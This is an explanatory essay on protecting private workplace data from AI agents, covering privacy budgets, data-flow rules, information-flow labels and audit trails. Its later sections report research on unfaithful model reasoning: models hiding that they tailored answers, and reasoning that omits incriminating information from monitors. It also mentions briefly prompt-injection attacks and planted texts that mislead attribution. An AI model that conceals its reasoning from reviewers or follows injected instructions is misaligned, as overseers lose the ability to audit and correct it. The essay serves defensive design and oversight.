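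This makes the ledger of spent budget a query audit that doesn't depend on modelling the reader. The sum auditor had to take into account that the analyst had seen Ana's figure, and the Disclosure Monitor had to include the rule about loading bays. The information ceiling on a complete retrieval log also holds however long the agent reasons, but its value depends on background knowledge. A reviewer who sees a total of 0.8 in the ledger knows the limit on what the database's answers reveal about any one person, without knowing what the agent asked itself afterwards.

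Post-processing also makes an agent's memory less of a problem. The agent can pass a saved noisy answer to another manager or a sub-agent without using more of the privacy budget, because the ledger already accounts for everything the answer could reveal.

Each new answer uses more of the budget. If ten sub-agents each have a budget of 1 for the same data, together they can use 10, which raises the privacy bound to e^10, or about 22,000. Lahjouji and Colaco say that the budget has to cover an agent's whole session. Even that is too narrow, because an agent can save its answers and start another session. Budgets that renew every month have the same problem. Over a year, monthly budgets of 1 can add up to 12 for a record that hasn't changed.

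*An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026) analyses the programs that do this accounting. An odometer reports a running limit on the privacy loss, and a filter decides whether to release another answer. Most existing filters and odometers track which noisy computations have run. Some also use the released answers, and in cases that Taylor and colleagues constructed, this allowed arbitrarily many more answers under the same guarantee. But where such a filter stops can then reveal something about the data. Some natural stopping rules break the guarantee for this reason, much as older auditors revealed figures by refusing queries.

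### What 5,000 counts cost

Suppose the company has 5,000 employees and gives its agent a total budget of 1. The agent requests 5,000 overlapping counts, such as how many people in each department and age group have taken more than six sick days. Because the privacy losses add up, an even split gives each count a budget of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. The noise then has a scale of 1/0.0002, or 5,000. Since every true count lies between 0 and 5,000, the answers are close to worthless.

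Simple addition allows for every answer leaking as much as possible in the same direction. In practice the leaks partly cancel, as the steps of a random walk do. The advanced composition theorem takes advantage of this by adding a small term δ to the right-hand side of the inequality, which permits rare outcomes to break the e^ε limit. If each of k answers uses ε₀, the total is

ε = ε₀ √(2k ln(1/δ)) + k ε₀ (e^ε₀ − 1)

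With k = 5,000 and δ at one in a million, the square root is about 372. Setting the total to 1 gives an ε₀ of about 0.0026, 13 times what simple addition allows. Normal (Gaussian) noise does better still, because its combined effect can be calculated exactly.

| Accounting method | Noise on each count | 95% of answers are within |
|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | Laplace, scale 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Advanced composition | Laplace, scale 385 | 1,150 |
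| Exact calculation for Gaussian noise | standard deviation 300 | 590 |

If 600 employees have taken more than six sick days, even the best of these methods could easily return 100 or 1,100. But the noise doesn't depend on the size of the database, so the same error would hardly matter in a register of 50 million people.

The theorem helps less when there are fewer queries. For forty counts, it reduces the noise scale only from 40 to about 34. The planning office could still learn roughly how many of the 5,000 employees are caring for a relative, but not whether 5 or 50 are on dialysis.

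Planning can save much more of the budget than better accounting. If the 5,000 counts are for separate groups, with each employee in only one, changing a record affects at most two counts. Noise of scale 2 is then enough for the whole table. Agents usually explore first, which uses more of the budget. At 0.1 per query, the nine or ten database queries that Ma and colleagues counted for a typical task would use up nearly all of it.

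### Budgets in working systems

*DPSQL+* (Matsumoto, Takakura and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sits between the user and the database. It accepts only SQL queries whose final output consists of aggregates such as counts and averages, so it would refuse `select * from office_texts`. It updates the budget before releasing each answer, and it can suppress any group with fewer than a chosen number of people.

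On a standard set of business data, DPSQL+ was about as accurate for counts, sums and averages as Qrlew, an earlier system, and slightly less accurate than SmartNoise SQL, but it allowed more queries than SmartNoise under the same total budget. At an ε of 0.1, Matsumoto and colleagues had to exclude one type of grouped query from the comparison because the privacy threshold had removed groups from its results. They built the system for human analysts and didn't test it with agents. Its ledger also lasts only until the program restarts, so a company that doesn't store the total budget used elsewhere would give an agent a new budget after each restart.

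*PIMENTO* (Sadia, Chen and Roy Chowdhury, 2026) uses existing software to convert free text, such as doctors' notes, into database tables. A language model then translates each question into SQL, and the system adds noise to the resulting count. Two correct translations can need very different amounts of noise. For example, to count patients whom cardiologists prescribed a certain drug, one query might link a cardiologist to hundreds of prescriptions, while another links each visit to a few medication orders. PIMENTO searches for the translation that needs the least noise, testing candidates on an artificial copy of the data so that the search doesn't keep using up the privacy budget.

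With its best-performing model, it translated 81.8% of test questions correctly, and for 75.3% it found a correct translation that also needed the least noise. Nearly one question in five would therefore have got an answer to a different question, even before noise was added. The artificial copy used an ε of 1.6, and each answer used another 1.0. After one question, a reader who began at even odds about a record could be up to 93% sure. After forty, the total by simple addition would be 41.6, which puts almost no limit on what the reader could infer. The guarantee also protects only one row at a time, so a patient with ten recorded visits has less protection than a patient with one.

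Those values are high for counting queries. *DPolicy* (2025), which manages budgets across many releases, describes values below 1 as suitable for counting queries but typically too small for training a useful model. It therefore lets an organisation set different limits for different uses.

Training a model to judge which queries are safe offers no such guarantee. *SAFENLIDB* takes that approach and reports better safety scores than older rule-based methods, but its best version scored only 64.4% on one benchmark and 84.6% on the other.

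### Facts about groups and work that needs names

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius set a stricter goal, that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a database that they couldn't learn without it. Alvim and colleagues credit Dwork with proving that no useful database can achieve this. If a manager knows that Eve takes three more sick days than the average employee, publishing the average reveals her figure, even if the company left her record out.

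Differential privacy permits such inferences because they don't depend on whether the database includes the person's data. Suppose a hospital publishes noisy counts showing that most people with a certain diet and a fixed appointment three times a week are on dialysis. An agent working for Eve's employer can combine this pattern with her roster and canteen order to infer that she is probably on dialysis. This doesn't violate the hospital's guarantee, because Eve has never been a patient there and the counts would be the same without her.

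The guarantee also rules out work that has to identify people. A fraud investigator needs the account number, and a doctor needs to know which patient had the abnormal result. With an ε of 1, a system that is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no can be right about one patient's diagnosis at most 73% of the time, which is too unreliable for a clinic to use.

Free text is also difficult because a person's information may be spread over many documents and there is no obvious unit of text to protect, as Sadia and colleagues point out. Some methods protect single words, but hiding one word does little to keep Eve's illness private if three documents point to it.

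*Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents* (2026) treats the randomness in a model's replies as the noise and derives limits on leakage from the length of the reply and the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. The DP-Fusion system is designed to keep sensitive details in a document out of a model's output. Rushil Thareja, one of its developers, acknowledges in *Keeping secrets with differential privacy* (2026), an article from the Abu Dhabi AI university MBZUAI, that the most private document would be an empty one.

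PIMENTO offers a compromise for casework in which a doctor can receive exact data on patients the hospital's policy allows them to see, and noisy counts for everyone else. If a researcher is already allowed to see some of the records, the system can also treat those as public when calculating the noise for a hospital-wide count. With 90% of the records authorised, this reduced the average noise by 11% to 56% on three test datasets.

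The privacy budget does not cover exact records. Lahjouji and Colaco say that nobody has yet worked out how to combine a privacy budget with access decisions and protected retrieval into one guarantee for an agent's whole task. If the canteen's agent reads Eve's lunch order in full and also receives noisy counts from the personnel database, the budget limits how much more the agent can learn from the counts, but not what it infers from her order.

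## Rules that follow data into an agent's outputs

A privacy budget can't help when the agent needs exact records. The company could instead let the agent read them and set rules for what it may derive and send out. Those rules need an enforcer, which could be the agent's own model, a second model that checks its work, or ordinary software that tracks where each value came from.

### Telling the model who may know what

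The easiest method is to describe everyone's permissions in the prompt and rely on the model to refuse. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury et al., 2025) tested this on two standard collections of database questions. Each database had four roles, ranging from one that could read everything to one that could read only a few tables. A question was forbidden to a role if answering it required a table or column hidden from that role. The model had to write the SQL or reply "Access Denied".

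On its own, GPT-4o-mini failed to refuse 29% of the forbidden questions in one collection and 24% in the other, and 35% of its refusals in the second collection were mistaken. When a separate call to the same model checked the SQL against the role's permissions, the share of forbidden questions not refused fell to 14% and 5%, and the share of refusals that were mistaken in the second collection fell to 22.5%. Long policies made every method less reliable.

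Current models would probably do much better, but Klisura and colleagues worked out the correct decisions with a simple program that compared each question's tables and columns with the role's permissions. A database can make the same comparison correctly every time, so there is little reason to give that job to a model.

In *Chain-of-Authorization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train the model to check permissions instead of only instructing it to. The system labels the user, texts and tools with permissions. Before answering, the model must write down which permissions the request needs, which ones the user has, and whether they match. Li and colleagues trained three small models this way and tested them on exam questions, questions about hazardous science, reading comprehension and phone commands. The models refused nearly all unauthorised requests.

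Most disguised or persuasive requests also failed. On the hazardous-science questions, they succeeded at most 0.27% of the time when the user had the wrong permission, but up to 9.12% of the time with the smallest model when the user had none. On permitted requests, accuracy ranged from 10.3 points below that of ordinary fine-tuning to 1.5 points above.

A failure rate of 0.27% is low for a person asking a few questions, but an agent that sends 1,000 forbidden requests would get two or three answers on average. Every text in these tests also came with a correct label. Eve's canteen order has no medical label, so the planning analyst's permissions would match and a model trained this way would answer.

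### A second model as the checker

A separate checker at least has no task of its own to finish. DAPLab, a data-systems lab at Columbia University, tested GPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Opus in this role, using a US tax rule that lets a business deduct only 50% of the cost of a meal. An agent's query had copied ten receipts into an expense table and given each a deductible percentage. The checker received the rule, the query and the results, and judged whether the query broke the rule. Each model judged ten queries, half of which followed the rule, at each of several reasoning settings.

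GPT 5.5 got 50% right, and Opus got less. GPT 5.5 did better only because it rejected every query, which always scores 50% on such a test.

Ten queries and one rule are weak evidence, and the lab was promoting its own alternative. Its researchers also published a much better result for an older model, GPT-5.2. In *Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026), the model judged 1,000 updates to records that may move only between certain states, such as from "created" to "approved". It made no mistakes but took about a hundred times as long as a program doing the same job.

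The most likely explanation is that the checkers had different information. For the updates, the prompt contained the permitted moves and the proposed one. For the receipts, the checker had to know which expenses came from meals, but DAPLab points out that the model can't see the path from receipt to expense. A checker might do far better if it also received the source rows, but it would still be slow, since checking one rule for one query took seconds.

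### Rules about the rows behind a result

DAPLab's alternative, Data Flow Control, needs no model. Its rules apply to provenance, meaning the record of which stored rows contributed to each row of an answer. In the five-person company, the rule that analysts may see totals but not individual figures would look like this:

```
SOURCE sick_days
CONSTRAINT COUNT(DISTINCT sick_days.employee) >= 2
ON FAIL REMOVE
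```

Suppose Ben is the only employee in the warehouse and the other four work in the office. An agent asks for each team's total sick days. The true answer has two rows, 13 for the office and 9 for the warehouse. The office row combines four people's records, but the warehouse row uses only Ben's, so the system removes the warehouse row.

Recording full provenance can make a query up to 10,000 times slower. Summers avoids this by rewriting the query so that the database calculates only what the rule needs:

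```
select team, total from
  (select team, sum(days) as total,
          count(distinct employee) as people
   from sick_days group by team) as t
where people >= 2
```

In tests on five database systems, the rewritten queries took almost no extra time. The agent can't argue with the rule or forget it, and the rule works however the agent words its SQL, within the class of queries that the system supports. (Those that use negation or recursion are left for later work.)

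Rules can also limit how data changes on the way to an output. One rule stops an agent from inventing expenses by blocking any that don't come from a real receipt. Another could let a doctor see customer profiles and health records separately but combine them only for customers who have consented.

However, the rule applies to each query separately, so an analyst who already has the company total of 22 can still subtract the office's 13 to get Ben's 9. DAPLab also lists as unfinished the case where an agent copies data into an intermediate table and then queries the copy. The rules do not cover what a model does with the rows after it receives them.

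Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Steering*, extend the method to an agent's tool calls and replies. They treat each pending call or reply as a row that the agent wants to insert into a table, and check the rules before allowing it. In one example, a user asks for Joyce's health record, and the agent can't find it and returns Jake's instead. A rule blocks any reply containing a social security number unless the number belongs to the patient the user named.

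Across four benchmarks and five open models, the checks cut the average rate of successful attacks and leaks from 30–74% to 0.2–14%. On one benchmark, ending the task at the first violation reduced task success by 36.2%, while telling the agent which rule it had broken and where to find permitted data raised it by 6.5%.

But the rule about Jake's number searches the reply for the number itself, and a similar search for "dialysis" would miss a reply that only hinted at it. Summers and colleagues let a rule call a language model to judge meaning, but that part of the check is only as reliable as the model.

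### Labels that results inherit

Information-flow control avoids judging meaning altogether. Multilevel databases attach labels to stored items, and here the labels also travel with everything made from those items. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft design that does this for agents. A label can be the set of people who may read a value. Anything made from several values may go only to people who were allowed to read all of them:

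readers(result) = readers(input 1) ∩ readers(input 2) ∩ …

Before the agent sends anything, a gate checks that every recipient is in that set. Suppose a payroll officer asks an agent to send the list of sick days to payroll and the new shift times to the whole office. A simple agent keeps everything it reads in one context, so one label covers all of it:

| Step | Who may read the context | Gate |
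|---|---|---|
| Reads the rosters | whole office | – |
| Reads the sick-day table | payroll | – |
| Sends the list of sick days to payroll | payroll | allows |
| Sends the shift times to the whole office | payroll | blocks |

The label doesn't depend on wording, so the agent can't remove it by summarising, translating or hinting at the data. If the software also labels saved notes and sub-agents' reports, the restriction still applies when the agent uses them a month later, even though the database's log would have no record of that use.

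In the last step, the shift times came only from the rosters, but the agent had already read the sick-day table when it wrote the message. The software can't tell whether the table affected the wording, so the message takes on the table's restrictions too. Researchers call this label creep. *APPA* (2026) states formally that labels in such a system can only become stricter during a task. An agent that has read the whole collection can therefore release its output only to people allowed to read every document in it.

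FIDES reduces the problem by keeping some data out of the model's context. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context's, the software saves the data under a name and adds only the name to the context. The model can then use the email tool to send "sick_days_0" to payroll without reading the table. The context's label still allows sharing with the whole office, so the agent can also send the message about shift times.

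CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design from the same year, separates planning from reading more strictly. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how one model writes a plan from the user's request alone, while a second, quarantined model reads the data but has no tools. The plan is a short program. For the payroll officer, it would fetch the sick-day table and send it to payroll, then fetch the rosters, have the quarantined model draft a notice from them, and send the notice to the office. The software that runs the program tracks each value separately, so the notice gets its label only from the rosters. If a step would break a rule, TechSpot explains, the software can block it or ask the user.

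Both designs were built mainly to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in text it will read. Neither stops every leak. An agent that sends Ben one reminder for each day of sick leave reveals the number 9 to anyone who counts the messages, even if their text is harmless. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes similar leaks through repeated actions, error messages and timing. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can see which tools FIDES calls may learn a little from the agent's choices. Preventing this completely would require forbidding almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret.

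### Quarantined readers, fixed formats and split tasks

An agent often can't plan its next step without knowing something about the hidden data. FIDES lets the agent ask a quarantined model a question and limit the reply to a fixed format, such as yes or no. The reply carries the label of the data it came from and a note of its format. The company can then decide that a yes-or-no reply reveals too little to matter and let the agent use it.

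Limiting an agent to short replies works well against prompt injection, because an attacker can't fit a useful instruction into the word "yes". It is a much weaker protection for secrets, since a "yes" to "Is Eve on dialysis?" reveals her medical condition. A company that relaxes labels for short replies must therefore also control which questions the agent asks and count them.

Hiding data has a price in usefulness. Costa and colleagues measured it on 97 everyday tasks with GPT-4o and no attacker present:

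| Tasks completed | Simple agent, no rules | Simple agent, rules enforced | FIDES, rules enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Some of the loss came from the model's mistakes, such as confusing the names of hidden values, and better models make fewer of those. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. A better model can't fix other losses, because many of the banking tasks asked the agent to follow instructions in a file that was untrusted under the rules, so blocking the agent was correct.

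These figures are for labels that mark data as trusted or untrusted. In the tests, the software never hid data because it was secret, and it didn't use fixed formats. The leak benchmark in Summers and colleagues' tests doesn't measure task success. There seems to be no good measurement yet of how much less useful work an agent does when secrecy labels follow everything it reads.

The closest thing is a simulation without language models in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026). It divided tasks of 20 tool calls among several agents and measured the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. Using more agents lowered this share, because an agent that never received the sensitive data kept an open label. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents lowered it further.

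The arrangement of the agents also mattered. With five agents and four sensitive calls per task, passing everything through a central coordinator added about 5 percentage points compared with letting agents talk directly. This is a problem for systems in which a lead agent collects its sub-agents' reports, because the lead agent is a central coordinator. But direct links have to be monitored, and there are 10 of them when five agents can all talk to each other and 190 when 20 agents can.

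*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a way to protect the lead agent. A sub-agent reads the sensitive data and keeps its tools, but the lead agent can't open the sub-agent's result without taking on the result's label. This works when the lead agent only has to pass the result along. If it has to combine results into one report, it must open them and take on their labels.

### Deciding what to release

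Even the best arrangement in Gregory and colleagues' simulation left many calls under a sensitive label. They conclude that such systems also need declassification, in which someone or something deliberately relaxes a label. The payroll officer would see that the blocked message contained only shift times and release it.

The guarantee is then only as good as that decision. A person who has to approve fifty messages a day will soon stop reading them, a risk that both Costa's and Tallam's papers mention. Tallam and Miller suggest letting low-risk actions through automatically and keeping the strictest approval for those that are irreversible or visible outside the company. *Agent libOS* (2026) notes that release rules can specify what may be released, by whom, where and when. It also lets a language model veto a release but never grant one, so a mistake by the model can block a harmless message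 but can't release a secret by itself.

Costa and colleagues describe another option, from earlier work by Siddiqui and others. The software estimates which inputs influenced an answer and has the model write the answer again from those alone. The new answer can have a less strict label because the model wrote it without the other inputs. Such estimates are hard to make reliably. A wrong estimate would not directly expose the omitted inputs, though the choice of which inputs to keep may still reveal something about them.

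*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labeling each output with how much information it contains about the protected data. Such labels would let a system release a count of absences while blocking a list of names. But the amount of information in an output, like the ceiling on a retrieval, depends on what the recipient already knows.

### Conclusions from unlabelled data

Too few labels cause the opposite problem. Everyone in the office may read Eve's three texts, so under the rule for readers, everyone may also read anything the agent makes from them. If the agent writes "Eve is probably on dialysis" and sends it to the whole office, the gate lets it through because every recipient may read all three texts. The tracking works correctly, but nobody has labelled the secret because it isn't in the data.

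Purpose limits offer some protection here. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not go on to use it in ways incompatible with them. Eve gave the canteen her dietary needs so that it could make her lunch. A label could list permitted purposes instead of permitted readers and follow the same rule of inheritance:

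| Text | Permitted purpose |
|---|---|
| Roster | planning shifts |
| Canteen order | preparing meals |
| Parking request | allocating bays |
| Anything made from all three | none |

The gate would now block the sentence about dialysis. The company wouldn't have needed a rule linking diets to kidney disease, or even to know the link existed, which is an advantage over the older inference controllers. But the gate would also block an estimate of how many lunches to cook if it used both the rosters and the canteen orders. To release the estimate, somebody would have to decide that this use was compatible with the original purposes, so declassification would again depend on judgement.

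The software also needs the purpose of each task. If the agent supplies the purpose, it may make a mistake, or a manager may have given it a false one. Tying the purpose to the account or tool the agent uses is safer, because the shift-planning agent then can't open canteen orders.

European law also treats some inferences as sensitive in their own right. Case C-184/20, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published much of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. No declaration stated anyone's sexual orientation, but readers could often deduce it from the partner's name. The court held that publishing such data counts as processing sensitive data under the GDPR, which forbids this unless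 a specific exception applies.

Health data belong to the same protected category. By the ruling's reasoning, Eve's three texts could count as health data if together they reveal her illness. The ruling doesn't settle that, because it concerned a short and fairly obvious deduction from a single published name. The same court went further in 2024, in case C-21/23. It treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data even though a customer might be buying for someone else, so the inference only had to be probable.

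Applied literally, the principle could extend the legal category to more and more data, as happens with software labels. A language model can draw a probable conclusion about someone's health from many ordinary documents, and a company that labelled them all as health data could hardly use an agent. If it labels none of them, it may be processing sensitive data without knowing it.

A workable compromise would be to keep purpose labels on the source texts and have a separate model check each outgoing message for claims about a named person's health. That model should only be able to block messages. It could flag the claim about Eve without tracing its source, since the sentence itself shows that it is about her health. It would probably miss some hints, and it couldn't stop the agent from acting on a conclusion that never appeared in a message.

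## What an audit trail of an agent's analysis would have to record

Suppose a hint about Eve's health gets past the message checker, and her manager passes her over for promotion. Months later she complains, and a reviewer has to find out what the agent told the manager and how it reached that conclusion. The database log's only line for the session shows that the agent's account read every office text at 10:02. The reviewer needs an audit trail complete enough to reconstruct what the agent read, what people asked it, what it concluded and who received the results.

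### A sample record

The reviewer's questions determine the fields. Here is an entry for one of the manager's forty questions, next to what the database logged:

| Reviewer's question | Database log | Record of the agent's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the task, and why? | account "planning_agent" | manager 7; purpose of the session: new shifts; purpose of this question: none given |
| What entered the context? | `select * from office_texts`, 10:02 | texts 1 to 300, with version numbers; no saved notes or profiles |
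| What did the manager ask? | – | 10:09, question 6 of 40: "Is Eve likely to be ill?" |
| What did the agent conclude, and about whom? | – | Eve, health: "probably on dialysis" |
| Who received the conclusion? | – | manager 7, on screen; the agent also saved a note to its memory |
| Which data did it rest on? | – | canteen order 41, roster 112 and parking request 230, according to a removal test |
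| What would a rerun need? | – | model version, settings, full prompt, written reasoning |

The audit trail would have to record a purpose for each question the agent asks, because a purpose such as planning new shifts can explain why it asked who leaves at noon but not why it asked about those people's debts. US analysts who search for an American in surveillance data collected under Section 702 already have to write down a reason for each search term.

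The context field has to cover everything the model received. Lahjouji and Colaco list six channels through which an agent can leak sensitive data: the queries it writes, the results it gets back, the arguments it passes to tools, its messages to other agents, what it writes to memory, and its final answer. Several of these channels also carry data into a later context. If the agent answers from a saved note, the record should identify the session that wrote the note and the texts the note was based on. For a semantic search, the record should identify the version of the index and the passages returned.

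Conclusions are harder to capture because the agent rarely states them as separate, explicit claims. It might write a paragraph about the whole team, or work out in its reasoning why Eve struggles in the afternoons but tell the manager only that she "may find afternoons difficult". A second model could turn the text into a list of claims about named people, but it would make mistakes, so the record should also keep the original wording. The list should include wrong and negative answers, since a false statement that Dev has kidney disease could harm him as much as a true one.

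Most of the records proposed for agents have no field for conclusions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 handbook, gives a sample log entry for one agent calling another. It contains the time, both agents' identities, the task number, the permissions, the outcome and a link to the parent task, but not the data read or anything concluded from them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) has a fuller list, which includes the purpose of the task, the inputs and outputs of each tool, the chain of delegation, and links from results to their sources. The links take the most resources to store and search. This list also has no separate entry for conclusions.

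### Recording from outside the agent

An agent that writes its own record can leave things out, by mistake or because an attacker has taken it over. In 2025, a security researcher found that Microsoft's Copilot assistant could summarise a file without leaving the usual entry in the audit log. Microsoft then fixed the fault.

The safer arrangement is a gateway, a separate program that the agent can't change and that carries all its traffic with the model, the databases, its memory and the people it writes to. The company has to block every other route, or the record will miss any traffic that bypasses the gateway.

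The order of reading and logging also matters. *Auditing without Leaks Despite Curiosity* (Attiya, Fernández Anta and colleagues, 2025) describes a reader that fetches a value and then pretends to crash before the system logs the access, so no audit will report it. For a single shared value, the paper's remedy is to store the value together with one bit for each reader. A single hardware instruction returns the value and flips the reader's bit, so a reader cannot get the value without being recorded. An office gateway can get a similar effect by releasing data only after it has saved the log entry. A crash between the two steps then leaves an entry for data the agent never received, which is a much less serious error than a missing entry. The drawback is that the agent cannot work when the log is unavailable.

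The company can also compare the gateway's log with the database's. Every query under the agent's account should appear in both, and one that appears only in the database's log means that the agent bypassed the gateway. This check won't detect data that the agent read from an ordinary file.

When an analysis involves several agents, someone has to link their records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns this job to whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents, even when the agents belong to different organisations. A company would need a contract to see the records of a supplier's sub-agent, and the supplier may consider those records confidential.

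### Which texts the conclusion rested on

For an ordinary SQL query, a database can work out exactly which rows produced an answer, because it knows every operation in the query. Database researchers write this provenance as a kind of formula, with a plus sign between alternatives and a multiplication sign between rows that the answer needs together. If a clerk asks whether anyone has taken more than six sick days, the provenance of the "yes" is

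Ben + Eve

since either record is enough, a case that the plain indispensable-record test misses. The formula for the agent's conclusion about Eve might look roughly like this:

(roster + parking request) × canteen order

The roster and the parking request each show the three early finishes, and the diet adds the remaining information. A language model has no list of operations to inspect, so nobody can read off a formula for how it combined these sources. Researchers instead remove parts of the context and see whether the answer changes, a method called context attribution.

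The simplest version removes one source at a time. Let C be the full context, Q the question, R the answer that the model gave, and s one of the sources. The score of s is

log P(R | Q, C) − log P(R | Q, C without s)

A high score means that the model would have been much less likely to give that answer without the source. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, point out that computing these scores takes one run of the model with all the sources and another with each source removed, so 400 documents require 401 runs. Forty answers would require 16,040. Scoring an existing answer takes less computation than writing a new one, but the model still has to read nearly the whole collection on every run.

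Liu, Kandpal and Raffel speed up this scoring by reusing calculations, testing whole paragraphs before single sentences, and using a smaller model from the same family in place of the large one. Together these shortcuts can make it more than 300 times faster, but somewhat less accurate.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) removes random sets of sources, about half of them each time, and fits a simple formula that predicts the answer's probability from which sources are present. Each source's weight in the formula is its score. The paper tests the method with 32 to 256 removals per statement, and in one example 32 were enough for a context of 98 sentences. The method works because a statement usually depends on only a few sources.

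They also distinguish the sources that led a model to make a statement from the sources that support it. If the agent misread Eve's order, a search for supporting texts might find nothing, while a removal test should still identify the order, so a reviewer investigating a false claim needs the removal test.

The newest method may be practical for large collections. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove that the number of model runs needed for a given accuracy does not have to grow with the length of the context. The proof assumes that the answer's probability changes smoothly as parts of the context fade out, and their experiments used a model with only a billion parameters. The method estimates the effect of removing one piece at a time, so it can't solve the problem of texts that duplicate each other.

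Removing one passage at a time often fails to identify the passages behind an answer when several support it. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, planted several texts in a model's context, each of which could lead it to the same wrong answer. When they removed one passage at a time, only 17% to 34% of the highest-scoring passages were planted ones, because the others still led the model to the wrong answer. Their own method scores groups of texts, discards the low-scoring groups and splits the high-scoring ones until single texts remain. It combines several ways of scoring, including adding texts to random selections of the others. Between 78% and 98% of the passages it picked were planted.

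They also tried pairs of planted texts that worked only in combination, which is closer to Eve's case. Testing each text by itself found 14% of them in one experiment and 36% in the other, while the group method found 95% and 91%.

On long documents, though, the method took 6 to 11 minutes per answer on a server with four powerful processors. At that speed, forty answers would take 4 to 7 hours. A company would probably run it only on conclusions about someone's health, money or beliefs, or after a complaint.

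Asking the model to cite its own sources takes much less computation. In the same tests, 63% to 88% of the texts that GPT-4o cited were correct. That share fell to between 37% and 57% when an attacker added an instruction not to cite the planted passage.

Another weakness of removal tests is that their scores depend on what the model already knows. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) trained three open models on a set of security documents, then asked them questions with six passages in the context, three from those documents and three from unseen ones. Training changed which passages the attribution methods ranked highest, even though the passages and questions were the same. A passage can score near zero because it is irrelevant or because the model could have answered without it, and the score doesn't show which. Trinh and colleagues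 adapted four methods to tell the two kinds of passage apart, and the best was right 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

A low score for the canteen order therefore wouldn't rule out its contribution to the inference, because no removal test can remove the model's knowledge of kidney diets. The sample record includes the test's name so that a reviewer doesn't mistake an experimental result for exact provenance.

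### Written reasoning as evidence

Reading the model's reasoning seems a much easier way to learn why it answered as it did. The Singapore Consensus recommends recording that reasoning, along with the plans the agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. The reasoning's value as evidence depends on whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer.

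*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) contains the most relevant measurements ("chain of thought" means written reasoning). The researchers gave 15 open models questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, and included signs of what the user would like to hear. In some tests, each model received a plain summary of the user's views. In others, it had to infer them from raw material such as emails, chat messages or browsing history. The material came either in the user's message or as tool output. The researchers then checked whether the answer followed the user's views and whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it.

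All 15 models recorded that decision less often when the material came from a tool, and less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw data. The share of answers that followed the user's views without recording the decision was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool output than for user messages. An office agent receives rosters and canteen orders as raw tool output, and the models' reasoning was least informative when both conditions applied.

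Telling the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source didn't reliably help. It narrowed the disclosure gap between tool output and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, much of the narrowing came from the models disclosing less about user messages. The study tested tailoring to opinions, so the rates for medical conclusions may differ. Another model did the grading, and a second grader found more disclosure overall but the same pattern.

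Misleading reasoning can also look conscientious. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines cases in which older models were supposed to stick to a source document but departed from it. GPT-4o's reasoning was mostly about the document's structure and never mentioned the departure. In 65% of the Claude traces, the reasoning included an argument that the source was misinformation, and the model then gave an unfaithful answer. A reviewer who saw only the reasoning might approve, because no one can see the fault without the original instruction. The audit trail therefore has to include the full prompt.

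A model may also write its reasoning after it has made its decision. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which a simple classifier read a model's internal state before the model had written any reasoning. The classifier predicted whether the model would use a planted hint as accurately as a monitor that read the entire reasoning afterward. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes continue reasoning long after settling on an answer, but also that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. A strong model may be able to connect three short texts about Eve without writing anything down.

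A newer model's reasoning doesn't necessarily reveal more to a reviewer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Reviewers also can't look up a standard figure for how reliable a model's reasoning is. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests.

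The agent's reasoning is still worth storing, because it can show that the agent made an inference much more reliably than it can show that the agent didn't. If the trace contains "no potatoes, no tomatoes, three afternoons a week, possibly dialysis", the agent connected Eve's diet and schedule to dialysis, whatever it told the manager. But her diet may have influenced the answer even if the trace never mentions it.

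### Rerunning the analysis

Removal tests and many other checks require running the model again, so the record must include the exact model version, its settings, the system's instructions, and everything the tools returned. Rerunning the tools could give different results, because the rosters may have changed since.

Even with all of this recorded, the model may give a different answer when rerun, so the trail also has to store the original answer. Reruns can show what the model tends to infer from those inputs. Suppose the agent infers dialysis in six of ten reruns with the canteen order and in one of ten without it. If the order made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise about 6% of the time, so a reviewer should do more reruns before relying on it.

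The provider may also have withdrawn the model by the time Eve complains. A company that runs an open model can keep a copy, but one that rents a model should run its removal tests soon after any sensitive conclusion, while the same version is still available. The provider may also not report the probability of a given answer, which is needed to calculate the standard scores. For GPT-4o-mini, Wang and colleagues instead compared the wording of new answers with the original.

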